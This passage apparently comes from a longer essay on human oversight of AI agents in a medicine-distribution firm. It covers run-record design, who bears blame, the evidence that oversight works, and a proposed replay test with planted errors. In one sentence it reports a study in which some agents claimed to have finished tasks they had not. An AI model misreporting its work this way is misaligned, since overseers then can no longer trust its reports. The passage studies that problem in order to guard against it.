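Software easily records the duty manager's clicks, but there may be no record of the meeting at which the operations director refused to pay for a second approver. A log can therefore be accurate and still make the most junior person look the most responsible. More detail about the manager's screen time would worsen this distortion and require closer monitoring of staff.

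Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The record should therefore cover decisions made higher up. Each run's entry could name the process owner and give the date they last reviewed the limits, the number of approvers on duty, and any recent request for more time or staff, with the answer. The duty manager should be able to read the record and add a note, such as "no time to check the last six". Nobody should be able to edit an entry without leaving the original visible.

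The company still decides what to record and may prefer not to keep evidence against its directors. Customers could require these fields in their contracts, and the owner of the medicines has good reason to do so. An investigator could also fairly hold a missing field against whoever could have kept it. If the company can't say what was on the screen, it shouldn't assume that the duty manager saw a warning.

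### Whether these measures reduce harm

The reasoning behind these measures is much better supported than their effect on harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By their standard, a complete run record does not in itself count as effective oversight. They also say that the conditions for effective oversight of AI are not yet understood.

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not an experiment. They say that whether companies can meet its demands is an open empirical question, but the evidence on current agents makes them doubtful. They cite a test of working agents in which some reported finishing a task they had not finished. A run record should therefore take the delivery time from the carrier or the depot, not from the agent. If a company can't meet the demands for a high-risk system, they advise postponing its use.

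Singapore's framework draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and shows that firms can implement many of these controls. But its case studies describe the companies' own systems, and companies have little reason to volunteer their failures. EY's survey is closer to direct evidence, but the organisations that more often stopped their agents' errors in time may simply be better run.

The distribution company could test the redesign itself, but waiting for enough real storms would take too long. On the figures above, an average of four errors get through under the old arrangement and 3.2 under the new one, if three of the errors are among the 40. The company would need roughly 90 storm runs under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It could learn much faster by replaying past storms with planted errors and randomly giving duty managers either the old list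 of 240 or the new list of 40. This would test whether managers stop more of the costly mistakes, though they might behave differently with real lorries waiting.
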